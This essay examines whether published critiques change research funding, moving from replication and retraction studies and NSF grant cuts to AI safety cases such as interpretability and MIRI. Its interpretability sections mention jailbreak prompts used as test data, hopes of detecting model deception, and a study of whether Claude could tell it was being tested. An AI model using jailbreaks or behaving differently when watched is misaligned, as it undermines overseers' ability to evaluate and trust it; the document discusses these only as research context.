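Journals retract only about one article in 10,000. Far more often, a later paper criticizes an article in a sentence that reports a conflicting result. *The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, 2015) looked for such sentences in 15,731 articles from the Journal of Immunology. Specialists sorted 15,000 citations by hand, and a program trained on their choices sorted the rest. Of 762,355 citations, 2.4% were negative, and about 7% of the cited papers received at least one negative citation.

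Catalini and colleagues compared the criticised papers with papers of the same age and a similar citation record. The two groups received similar numbers of citations for about eight years, after which the criticised papers received slightly fewer. Citations to the criticised papers did drop markedly compared with all other papers, but the criticised papers had been unusually prominent, so they had more attention to lose.

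The same illusion could arise in the history of AI. Critics write about approaches that are attracting attention, and an approach at its peak is likely to lose some of that attention even if no one criticises it. A historian who compares a criticised approach with an obscure one will blame the critique for part of a normal decline.

Catalini and colleagues did not measure funding, and the negative citations they studied are much milder than a critique of a research approach. About 84% appeared in results and discussion sections, where immunologists mostly compare findings, so immunologists probably seldom used them to argue that a whole line of research had no future.

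### Failed replications

A failed replication is a more serious criticism, because another team repeated the study and did not get the same result. Such failures are common. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 published claims and confirmed 151, or 55%.

Much of the evidence on what happens after a replication attempt comes from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which in 2015 published its attempts to repeat 100 experiments. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) and *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) both use its results. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) also uses them and adds papers from economics and from the journals *Nature* and *Science*.

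Two other teams collected replications more widely. In economics, Coupé and Reed (*Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, 2022) started with 204 replicated papers and searched 112,000 others for close matches. In psychology, Clark, Connor and Isch (*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, 2023) followed 228 papers that had all failed to replicate.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Citations after a failed replication |
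|---|---|---|---|
| Schafmeister | 95 replications in psychology | Several alternative contrast groups | Little evidence of any change |
| von Hippel | 98 psychology articles from 2008 | Articles that replicated | 5% to 9% lower, not significantly different from zero |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science | Papers that replicated | 1.2 a year lower, with an interval from 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher |
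| Coupé and Reed | 74 to 142 economics papers with close matches | Matched papers, and papers with positive or mixed replications | Median estimates from 0.4 a year lower to 1.7 higher, nearly all insignificant |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 psychology papers | The same papers' earlier trend | 14% lower, statistically significant and growing with time |

These researchers disagree about whether failed replications reduce citations, but they agree that any fall is small. Even the largest estimate, 14%, is about a fifth of the loss after a retraction. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate had been receiving about 15 more citations a year than papers that replicated, so a relative loss of one citation hardly changed their lead.

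The 14% estimate is also the most likely to be too high. Clark and colleagues had no outside comparison group, and they acknowledge that other changes could explain the decline. Psychologists became more critical of their field's older methods during the same years, and might have cited these papers less even if nobody had repeated the experiments.

Coupé and Reed may have erred in the other direction, by understating the citation penalty for papers that fail to replicate. Close matches were easiest to find for papers with few citations, so their result is weaker evidence about famous work, and their estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest penalty. In *Do Replications Make a Difference?* (2023), they revised the method to allow for papers whose citations were already on different trends before the replication. Their preferred estimates showed papers that failed to replicate receiving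 more citations than the others, while looser matching suggested a small and statistically insignificant loss. Weinerova and colleagues are now using matched papers to study more than 1,000 replications from different fields, but their results are still preliminary.

The effect may be small partly because few researchers notice the criticism. Von Hippel found that less than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that after a paper failed to replicate, only 12% of citations to it acknowledged the failure. Authors may also know about a failure and cite the paper anyway, perhaps because it introduced a question or a method they still use.

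The closest parallel to a published critique comes from economics, where the American Economic Review, one of the field's leading journals, prints comments that re-examine its papers. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) reviewed the comments published as replications between 2010 and 2020. Other economists barely cited the comments, and citations to the original papers did not change, even when a comment had identified a substantial problem.

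None of these replication studies tracked grants. A review panel might turn down a proposal to extend a discredited experiment while other researchers continue to cite that experiment in their introductions. The retraction study suggests this matters, since citations to existing work fell much less than the number of new papers or NIH funding did. Small effects on citations could therefore accompany larger effects on funding. However, the retraction figures include cases of fraud, which probably deters funders more than a failed replication does.

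### The Senate list and the grant terminations of 2025

A recent political dispute allows a more direct comparison between criticism and grants. In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, published a report attacking 3,483 NSF grants, according to a reply by the House Science Committee Democrats. Cruz said the grants, worth more than $2.05 billion, promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or neo-Marxist ideas. He released the database of grants in February 2025, and in April NSF terminated more than a thousand grants. Cruz objected to the politics of the research more than to its chances of success, so the report is a critique only in a loose sense. But it identified individual grants, so it is possible to count how many of them NSF later cut.

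Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, compared the grants NSF terminated with Cruz's list, using data from Grant Watch, a project that tracks changes in federal science funding. Of the 1,041 grants that NSF terminated in April 2025, 469 (45%) were on the list. The share was 82% in biology, 34% in computer science and 20% in NSF's technology and innovation directorate.

The 45% should be compared with the share of all NSF grants that were listed. Cruz said listed grants made up just over 10% of the awards made under the Biden administration, which leaves at most about 31,000 unlisted grants. NSF terminated 572 of those, or roughly 2%, compared with more than 13% of the listed ones. A listed grant was therefore about seven times as likely to be terminated.

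That is a strong association, but it would also appear if nobody at NSF had opened Cruz's list. If an official ordered to end DEI spending searched the agency's database for words such as "equity" and "underrepresented", they would find many of the same grants that Cruz's staff found. President Trump had issued orders against DEI across the government before the terminations, so the political aims he shared with Cruz are a plausible common cause of both the list and NSF's cuts.

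According to Undark (2025), NSF did not appear to have acted on Senator Cruz's complaints by 21 February, four months after his report. The delay is easier to explain if the president's order, rather than Cruz's report, prompted the agency to act, but the report could still have guided the agency once the order arrived.

There is some evidence that the report influenced the cuts. Michigan Public (2025) reported in February that NSF staff were using parts of the report's list of DEI-related words to screen thousands of active grants for compliance with the president's orders. Without that list, staff would have needed another one and might have picked out different grants. The report may therefore have caused the loss of particular grants, even if the president's orders would have led to a cut of the same size without it.

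NIH offers a rough comparison because Cruz's list covered only NSF. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counts more than 3,800 grants that the government terminated or froze at the two agencies that year. The administration cut NIH grants without a Senate list, so it evidently did not need one to make large cuts. But the two agencies fund different research, and the comparison cannot show how many NSF grants would have survived without Cruz's list.

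Mistakes in the list would provide a better test. Undark reports that one listed project aimed to help throat cancer patients recover faster from radiation therapy. An official reading proposals carefully would be unlikely to choose it as an example of DEI. If NSF had terminated many grants that Cruz's staff included by mistake, while sparing similar ones they missed, the list or its keywords would be the likely reason. Thimons's totals do not separate the mistakes from the deliberate targets.

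The count also stops in April 2025, and some of the money was later restored. By October, the database described in Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025) marked 417 NSF grants as possibly reinstated after appeals, settlements and court orders. If reinstated, those grants would not count toward a lasting funding shift.

### From laboratories and journals to AI

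Supporters of a finding can no longer defend it once it is retracted, but supporters of an approach can dispute a critique of it, because the critique is a forecast. A funder in 1969, for example, could reasonably have disagreed with Minsky and Papert's judgement of networks with several layers. A critique is therefore weaker evidence than a retraction. But it applies to much more research, because a persuasive one gives a funder a reason to stop paying for everything the approach might produce.

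The role of fraud in these results is another reason not to apply the 74% to AI. Critics of neural networks, machine translation and robots mostly accused researchers of exaggeration and poor results, not of inventing data. Retractions for honest error are a closer parallel, and they did not measurably reduce citations of related work. A retraction also usually coincides with the news that the work was bad, so Azoulay and colleagues measured the combined effect of the notice and the news, not the effect of the notice alone.

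Changing direction is also easier within a biomedical field than in AI. A biomedical scientist can move from one protein to another and keep the same laboratory and skills. The neural network group at SRI had to learn a new programming language and find a new sponsor for its robot. That difficulty should make AI researchers slower to abandon an approach because of a critique, and perhaps more reluctant to return to it.

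The largest difference lies in who makes the decisions. NIH spreads them over many review panels, so the average loss is reasonably stable. In AI, a few officials have often controlled the money, and there the average could be seriously misleading. Suppose critics attack 20 approaches, each receiving $10 million a year. If panels respond by trimming every budget by 5%, the total loss is $10 million. If each approach depends on one official, and 19 officials ignore the critique while one closes the programme, the total loss is also $10 million. The average fall is 5% in both cases, but people would write histories only of the second, describing a critique that destroyed a field.

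South Korea's response to a scientific fraud is closer to the second case. In 2005 Woo-Suk Hwang and his colleagues claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The journal Science retracted the paper within a year, and Azoulay and colleagues report that the South Korean government then cut back its investment in stem cell research for five years. In 2007 Harvard researchers showed that some of the team's lesser claims offered useful clues to other ways of making such cells. By then many scientists had abandoned the subject, and the government's restrictions would last several more years.

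## Have critiques of AI safety approaches changed who gets funded?

AI safety is a small field, and its critics, researchers and funders often argue on the same public forums. This makes it easier to show that a funder knew of a critique than it was with ARPA in the 1960s. It is still hard to tell whether the critique changed the funder's decision.

Two approaches, interpretability and agent foundations, have faced criticism from inside the field for years. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study how an ideal reasoning agent would behave, which its supporters hope will help make AI safe. Companies pay for much of the interpretability work themselves. When one of their teams changes its priorities, salaries and computing time move to other work, so funding can shift without anyone cancelling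 a grant.

### The argument against interpretability in 2023

Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of the field, tries to work out what procedure a network's individual parts carry out together. Many of its supporters hope it will reveal whether a model is deceiving its users.

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticised a list of 20 ways interpretability research might reduce the risks of AI. The list was by Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Segerie argued that almost anything people might want to do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it. For example, someone worried about deception can test how a model behaves or read the reasoning it writes out. He also doubted that researchers could make a model safe by listing its internal features and looking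 for dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to pictures of guns might mean that the model is dangerous or only that it can recognise a gun.

Segerie, who taught courses in AI safety, thought too many beginners were choosing interpretability. He counted 14 interpretability projects among the 16 final ones at ARENA, an advanced training programme. An ARENA organiser replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that students had copied the researchers around them. The count is therefore better evidence of what was fashionable than of where the field's money went.

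In a comment on Segerie's essay, Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected to its way of judging research. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Still, he agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford answers people who would rather improve models than analyse them. He writes that even if he held that view, he would hope someone else was willing to take the opposite one.

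Some researchers had left interpretability before Segerie's critique appeared, so it can't have caused their departures. Segerie noted that Redwood Research and Conjecture, two safety organisations, had partly moved to other work, while Apollo Research, DeepMind and OpenAI had active new interpretability teams. His essay also did not stop the field from growing.

DeepMind's researchers knew the argument. Nanda had commented on a draft, and his colleague Rohin Shah replied to the published version, describing DeepMind's interpretability work as a bet on creating tools that new safety techniques could use. Segerie also debated the subject with Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo in front of an audience that September, according to the transcript *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Yet DeepMind later invested heavily in a new technique, the sparse autoencoder. Segerie later wrote that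 sparse autoencoders were one of the main reasons he had become more hopeful about interpretability.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. Most of these numbers help represent many unrelated concepts, so reading them one at a time reveals little. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread".

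A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle these combinations. It converts the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. In its simplest form it works like this:

f = max(0, Ax + b)

x̂ = Cf + d

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

x is the original list of activations, f is the longer list, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training adjusts A, b, C and d to minimise the loss. The first term penalises inaccurate copying, the second penalises large or numerous entries in f, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry of f, called a feature, will then stand for one concept that a person can understand.

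The penalty can cause training to discard information. Suppose λ is 0.1. A perfect copy whose entries add up to 8 has a loss of 0.8, while a copy with a squared error of 0.3 and entries adding up to 3 has a loss of 0.6. Training favors the second copy because its loss is lower.

Early results from sparse autoencoders on very small models were encouraging, and Astral Codex Ten says that tens of millions of dollars went into the field. But when Anthropic, the maker of Claude, applied the technique to a large model, Stephen Casper of MIT, a long-standing critic, complained in *EIS XIII* (May 2024) that the company had presented cherry-picked examples. He wrote that Anthropic had not yet shown that sparse autoencoders were "helpful and competitive" for finding and fixing faults that matter for safety.

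### Google DeepMind tests its own method

Smith, Rajamanoharan and their colleagues on DeepMind's team published such a comparison in March 2025. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so they could not check directly whether their autoencoders had found them. Instead they chose a practical task, detecting whether a user's request was harmful.

They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, much as the response unit in Rosenblatt's perceptron did. They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. Some of the test requests were jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into obeying) that were not in the training data. Others looked harmful but were harmless, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous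 question.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe given only the rebuilt activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information needed for the task.

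Smith and colleagues reported one success. The features helped them notice accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They thought they could have found these differences without an autoencoder with more time.

DeepMind's team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that they would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone, and cited negative results from three other projects. One of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), compared autoencoders with simpler ways of detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues later admitted in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare them with. They had "really wanted" the autoencoders to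 do better, so the admission went against their own interest. Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, were also on the DeepMind team, so the two sets of results were not fully independent.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment had tested, arguing that even an autoencoder that broke the activations down perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. Smith and colleagues allowed for this possibility, since they did not know whether the autoencoder had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single such concept. If Marks is right, the team may have drawn too strong a conclusion, but its decision was still based on the experiments.

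Critics may have influenced which experiments the team ran. Casper had asked whether the technique could compete with alternatives on useful tasks, and ten months later DeepMind published a test of almost exactly that. Segerie had also asked researchers to compare interpretability with simpler methods. If so, this would be an example of critiques affecting funding slowly, by changing the standards other people apply. But careful machine learning researchers routinely compare new methods with simple ones, and Smith and colleagues said they ran the test because they had no known correct answers to check against.

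It is also hard to separate the critics from the researchers. Smith and colleagues referred readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) for a fuller list of problems with autoencoders. Casper helped write that paper, as did Nanda and another member of the DeepMind team. Some people in interpretability both criticized methods and built them, whereas the critics and builders of perceptrons belonged to rival camps by 1969.

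### After the decision

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the broader case to the public in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compared AI models to the weather, which nobody predicts by following individual molecules. They argued that a short explanation of a model with terabytes of weights would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They described several techniques that had caused excitement and then disappointed, and concluded that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources. Hendrycks had a competing approach to promote, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits.

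The essay came out on 15 May 2025, about two months after DeepMind's decision, and cited that decision as evidence, so it recorded DeepMind's loss of confidence. The publication date alone doesn't rule out an earlier influence, because Hendrycks had been making similar arguments for years. Segerie's 2023 essay even contains a joke about Hendrycks avoiding interpretability, so his opinion was well known in the field. But Smith and colleagues did not give his opinion as a reason for DeepMind's decision.

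Anthropic's behaviour is also hard to explain by the critics' influence. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more interpretability research, weeks after DeepMind's team had announced its change. People at both companies could read the same critics and negative results. AI Frontiers published a complaint that attention to the field depended too much on the sentiments of "Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If so, a critic would have had to persuade those few people, and Amodei, the most prominent of them, publicly disagreed in 2025.

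That year, Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead, because researchers would not reach a deep and reliable understanding before competition pushed companies to deploy very powerful systems. In December 2025, his team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would now work on problems that matter directly for safety and measure progress on practical tasks, whether or not the methods counted as mechanistic interpretability.

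In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda began with research that had influenced his thinking, starting with Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. This useful result from a rival laboratory had helped change his mind about what to work on. A commenter on Nanda's proposal objected that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted what their theories would be good for, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years.

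The evidence against sparse autoencoders kept growing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested them on artificial data with known features, because the true features in real data are unknown. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features.

Results for the wider field were better. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that most neurons in large language models are understandable after all. A preliminary check of one model suggested that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main function, if their positive and negative activity are counted separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considered the work important but thought some of the reaction was exaggerated. Leading researchers had evidently had doubts of their own. Cammarata had previously left the subject feeling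 pessimistic, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, and Chris Olah of Anthropic, the field's best-known pioneer, had warned that much of what happens in a network might be impossible to observe.

### Money and people

Investors kept funding interpretability after DeepMind's decision. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, in a deal that was probably well under way before DeepMind published its results. It raised another $150 million in February 2026, after those results, the AI Frontiers essay and Nanda's change of approach. However, Goodfire's investors hope for commercial products, so they could agree with the critics that the research won't prevent a catastrophe and still expect to make money.

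Recent calls for new researchers differ in whether they list interpretability. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* includes mechanistic interpretability among the programme's research areas. An American fellow gets $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 over four months. OpenAI's April 2026 call for fellows gave priority to areas such as safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). It did not list interpretability. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI had lost interest, because the fellows would have no access to the company's internal systems and its own interpretability team could continue without them.

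In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Pranjal Garg sorted four fellowship programmes' projects by theme. He describes each project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next generation should learn. Project lists are therefore a good place to look for a critique's effect on newcomers, the people Segerie most wanted to redirect. Finding a shift would require sorting the same programmes' lists from before August 2023 in the same way. Segerie's own figures can't be used for the earlier period because they came from a different course and from weekend hackathons.

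Changing labels for research areas would complicate even a careful count. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate research area and associates Nanda, Marks and Amodei with it. If a researcher switches from training autoencoders to building probes to detect deception, one analyst will count a loss for interpretability and another will count no change.

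There are also no good public figures for spending by approach. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describe an attempt in spring 2026 to find or estimate the staff and annual spending of every AI safety organisation, almost entirely from public information. Those estimates would be useful, but they cover a single period, so they cannot show what changed after a critique. The large companies rarely reveal what they spend on individual research teams.

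Of the five relations, a common cause best fits the case of sparse autoencoders at DeepMind. Disappointing experiments led the team to reduce its investment and gave outside critics their strongest material. Casper or Segerie may also have hastened the reduction modestly, by persuading the team to run demanding comparisons sooner than it otherwise would have. The team's planning documents from 2024 could settle this, especially if they recorded why it chose those tests. Interpretability as a whole may not have lost funding. Wiblin describes a field that grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and most of Segerie's warnings came before or during that growth.

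### A critic who became a funder

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, was for years the main centre for agent foundations. Its researchers studied questions such as how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved.

Holden Karnofsky published the best-known critique of the institute in May 2012, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, and in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* he advised against giving to the institute. He objected, among other things, that it neglected the difference between agents and tools. A tool AI would work like a route planner, which calculates the best route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. If developers could build powerful tools like this, they might not need a theory of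 safe agents. Karnofsky also questioned the institute's achievements and how it was run.

GiveWell had not been funding the institute, so any financial effect of Karnofsky's critique would have come through other donors. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, accepted several of the complaints about its management, and in 2013 the institute took its present name and concentrated on mathematical research. The critique may have helped bring about those changes, but finding out whether it cost the institute money would require asking people who considered donating in 2012 and decided not to.

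Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and gives away most of the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By 2016 he had publicly changed his mind about the importance of risks from advanced AI. That year Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant to MIRI and, with the decision, published serious reservations about MIRI's research. Its advisers had concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations, and that this work had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support.

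Larger grants followed:

| Year | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | $500,000 |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | At least $2.1 million | Two years | At least $1.05 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Two years | $3.85 million |

The 2019 grant overlapped with the one from 2017, so its row only looks like a reduction. While both were running, MIRI received at least $2.3 million a year on average. About $1.5 million of the 2020 grant came from another donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo.

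Open Philanthropy explained the increase in 2017 partly by an outside machine learning expert's very favourable review of logical induction, MIRI's new method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It had also made more grants to other AI safety groups, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others. For the 2019 and 2020 grants, it left the amount to a committee it had set up to support organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. The later amounts therefore reflect a change in who decided as well as any change of opinion about the mathematics.

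### Why a funder might pay for work it doubts

A funder may think research is worth paying for even if it will probably fail. Suppose a funder believes a project has a 95% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of producing something worth $100 million. The expected value is $5 million, so a grant of $1.25 million is a reasonable gamble. A critic who shows that the project will probably fail has told this funder nothing new. To stop the grant, the critic would have to show that the chance of success is much smaller than 5%, or that the same money would do more good elsewhere.

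The advisers' criticism may have caused each grant to be smaller than it would otherwise have been, even though the grants rose over time. If Open Philanthropy would have given MIRI $1 million in 2016 after a favourable review, the advisers' doubts cost MIRI $500,000 that year. The best evidence would be the sums that staff had in mind before they read the advisers' reports.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which worked on machine learning. That was $10 million a year, eight times what it recommended for MIRI that year. Open Philanthropy was therefore giving agent foundations more money than before, but spending much more on other work. The advisers had compared MIRI's agenda unfavourably with other research, so the funding fits their advice better than MIRI's rising grants alone would suggest. But Open Philanthropy said that it supported OpenAI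 largely to gain influence over how the company developed AI, and it could have had that aim whatever it thought of MIRI.

Publication probably mattered less than the advice itself. Open Philanthropy had already heard the advisers' objections and decided on the first grant when it put them online, so the published text recorded advice that had already influenced the decision. Publication could still have discouraged other donors, but it did not discourage all of them. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, more than all four grants in the table combined, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave more than $4 million.

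### MIRI gives up on its own plan

A decision by MIRI eventually reduced the money for its agent foundations research. From 2017 the institute had put much of its effort into new, largely secret lines of research. In a December 2020 strategy update, it announced that these had mostly failed and that its leaders no longer had much hope in them. Agent foundations, a separate programme, continued for a while.

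In January 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders had come to believe that research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would have to stop the race to build more powerful systems. The agent foundations team left the institute later that year.

MIRI's leaders had thus reached, for different reasons, nearly the same conclusion as Open Philanthropy's advisers had in 2016, that the institute's technical work was unlikely to reduce the risks by much. The advisers preferred research on the machine learning systems that companies were building, but MIRI's leaders thought this research would also fail, and the rapid progress of large language models had given them new reasons for urgency. MIRI didn't have to persuade any donor before shifting money to policy, because it had received much of its funding as general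 support.

A common cause again fits best, since slow progress in the research worried both the advisers and, eventually, the researchers themselves. Karnofsky's 2012 critique poorly explains a change that came almost twelve years later, after he had helped give the institute millions of dollars. The critique might have had a slower effect by steering talented newcomers towards machine learning, leaving MIRI with fewer people to solve its problems. Finding out would require records of who considered working there in those years and why they chose something else.

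## How can a new critique's effect on safety funding be judged?

Olazaran had to ask officials about *Perceptrons* twenty years after it came out. Anyone who studies the next critique of an AI safety approach can get better evidence by finding out what funders plan before the critique appears and tracking what they fund afterwards. The main complication is that funding for the whole field is growing so fast that an approach can fall out of favour and still receive more money every year.

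### Who pays for AI safety research

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone.

Other counts of the same funder's giving differ. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, puts the 2025 total at over $400 million. Coefficient supplied that figure privately, and it also funds 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) also gives a total of about $400 million, based on public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, but its compiler does not know how much Coefficient gave in unpublished grants. The difference of about $50 million probably depends on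 what each count includes as AI safety.

That difference is larger than the first round of the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the total as over £27 million for more than 60 projects. Governments, charities and companies contribute to the fund, and OpenAI pledged £5.6 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that pledge in dollars, so a careless analyst could count it twice, once as company spending and once as part of the fund.

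The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, could become as important a funder as Coefficient. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) values its stake at around $130 billion. The foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but much of that is for health, jobs and community programmes. Its "AI resilience" programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, according to Wojciech Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme covers the safety of AI models, but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

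AI companies keep most of their spending on their own safety teams secret, and some of their outside support is in kind. For example, Thinking Machines offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its own service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026), and a database of cash grants would miss these credits.

A much larger source is the wealth created when AI companies go public. In Smith's (2026) interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient discussed an estimate that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away 10% of this each year, they would give nearly $40 billion annually. That amount covers every cause, but even 5% of it would exceed the total AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. The bulletin's estimates add up to roughly $550 million for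 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though some of the money is counted twice.

The same wealth could also disappear. Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, have set aside a stake in Anthropic for giving. Forbes India's *Change agents* valued that stake at an estimated $500 million. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted cited an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of these companies "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A crash would reduce funding for every safety approach at once, however persuasive its critics had been.

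Public money can stop just as suddenly. In February 2026 UK AISI promised in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that applications for a second round would open that summer. The Alignment Project later said on its site that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. The missing round affected mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as people working on economic models of alignment. But someone who had published a critique of those economic models that spring could easily have claimed credit, since the first round had funded such work.

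### An approach that grows and loses ground

Suppose total safety funding triples from $100 million to $300 million a year, roughly the rate of growth in the bulletin's estimates, while one approach's share falls from 30% to 20%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total safety funding | $100 million | $300 million |
| The approach's share | 30% | 20% |
| The approach's money | $30 million | $60 million |
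| Its money at the old share | $30 million | $90 million |

The approach's funding has doubled, so its researchers may not notice that anything is wrong. But it receives $30 million less than it would have if it had kept its old share, and any explanation of the lost share must account for that gap. The approach's growth alone does not show that a critic had no effect.

An approach's share of safety funding can fall while its dollar total rises, even if no funder changes its mind. If the old funders still spend $100 million and give the approach 30%, and new donors spend $200 million and give it 15%, each group contributes $30 million. The approach then receives $60 million, twice as much as before, but its share falls from 30% to 20%. A critique may have discouraged the new donors, or they may have arrived with other interests. If an analyst counts the OpenAI Foundation's grants for research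 on young people as safety funding, those grants reduce the share of every older approach in the same way.

A shortage of people can have the same effect. If an approach's senior researchers can supervise only twice as many colleagues as before, it cannot sensibly triple its spending. Funders can also be short of people. Coefficient says staff time is the main thing preventing it from having more impact. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there when it was still Open Philanthropy, blamed a lack of grantmakers for the low level of those grants over the previous year or two. He added that he and his colleagues had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. An approach may therefore lose share because funders had no time to look for good proposals in it.

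When total funding crashes, an approach can lose money even as funders come to favour it more. If the total falls from $300 million to $100 million and the approach's share recovers from 20% to 30%, its funding halves from $60 million to $30 million.

### Critics who also give out grants

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. An argument can reach most of them through a few conversations, long before anyone publishes it. 80,000 Hours says grantmakers spend much of their time reasoning privately with colleagues and doing sensitive research they can't publish. A published critique may therefore only record advice a funder has already followed, as with Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI.

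Sometimes the critic and the grantmaker are the same person. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) says he has had three opportunities to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances. Scott Alexander announced in *Open Thread 428* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he would help evaluate the fund's applications in 2026. If such a writer attacks an approach and then gives low scores to applications that propose it, the article may have had no effect on funding, as with Jack Schwartz's cuts at DARPA.

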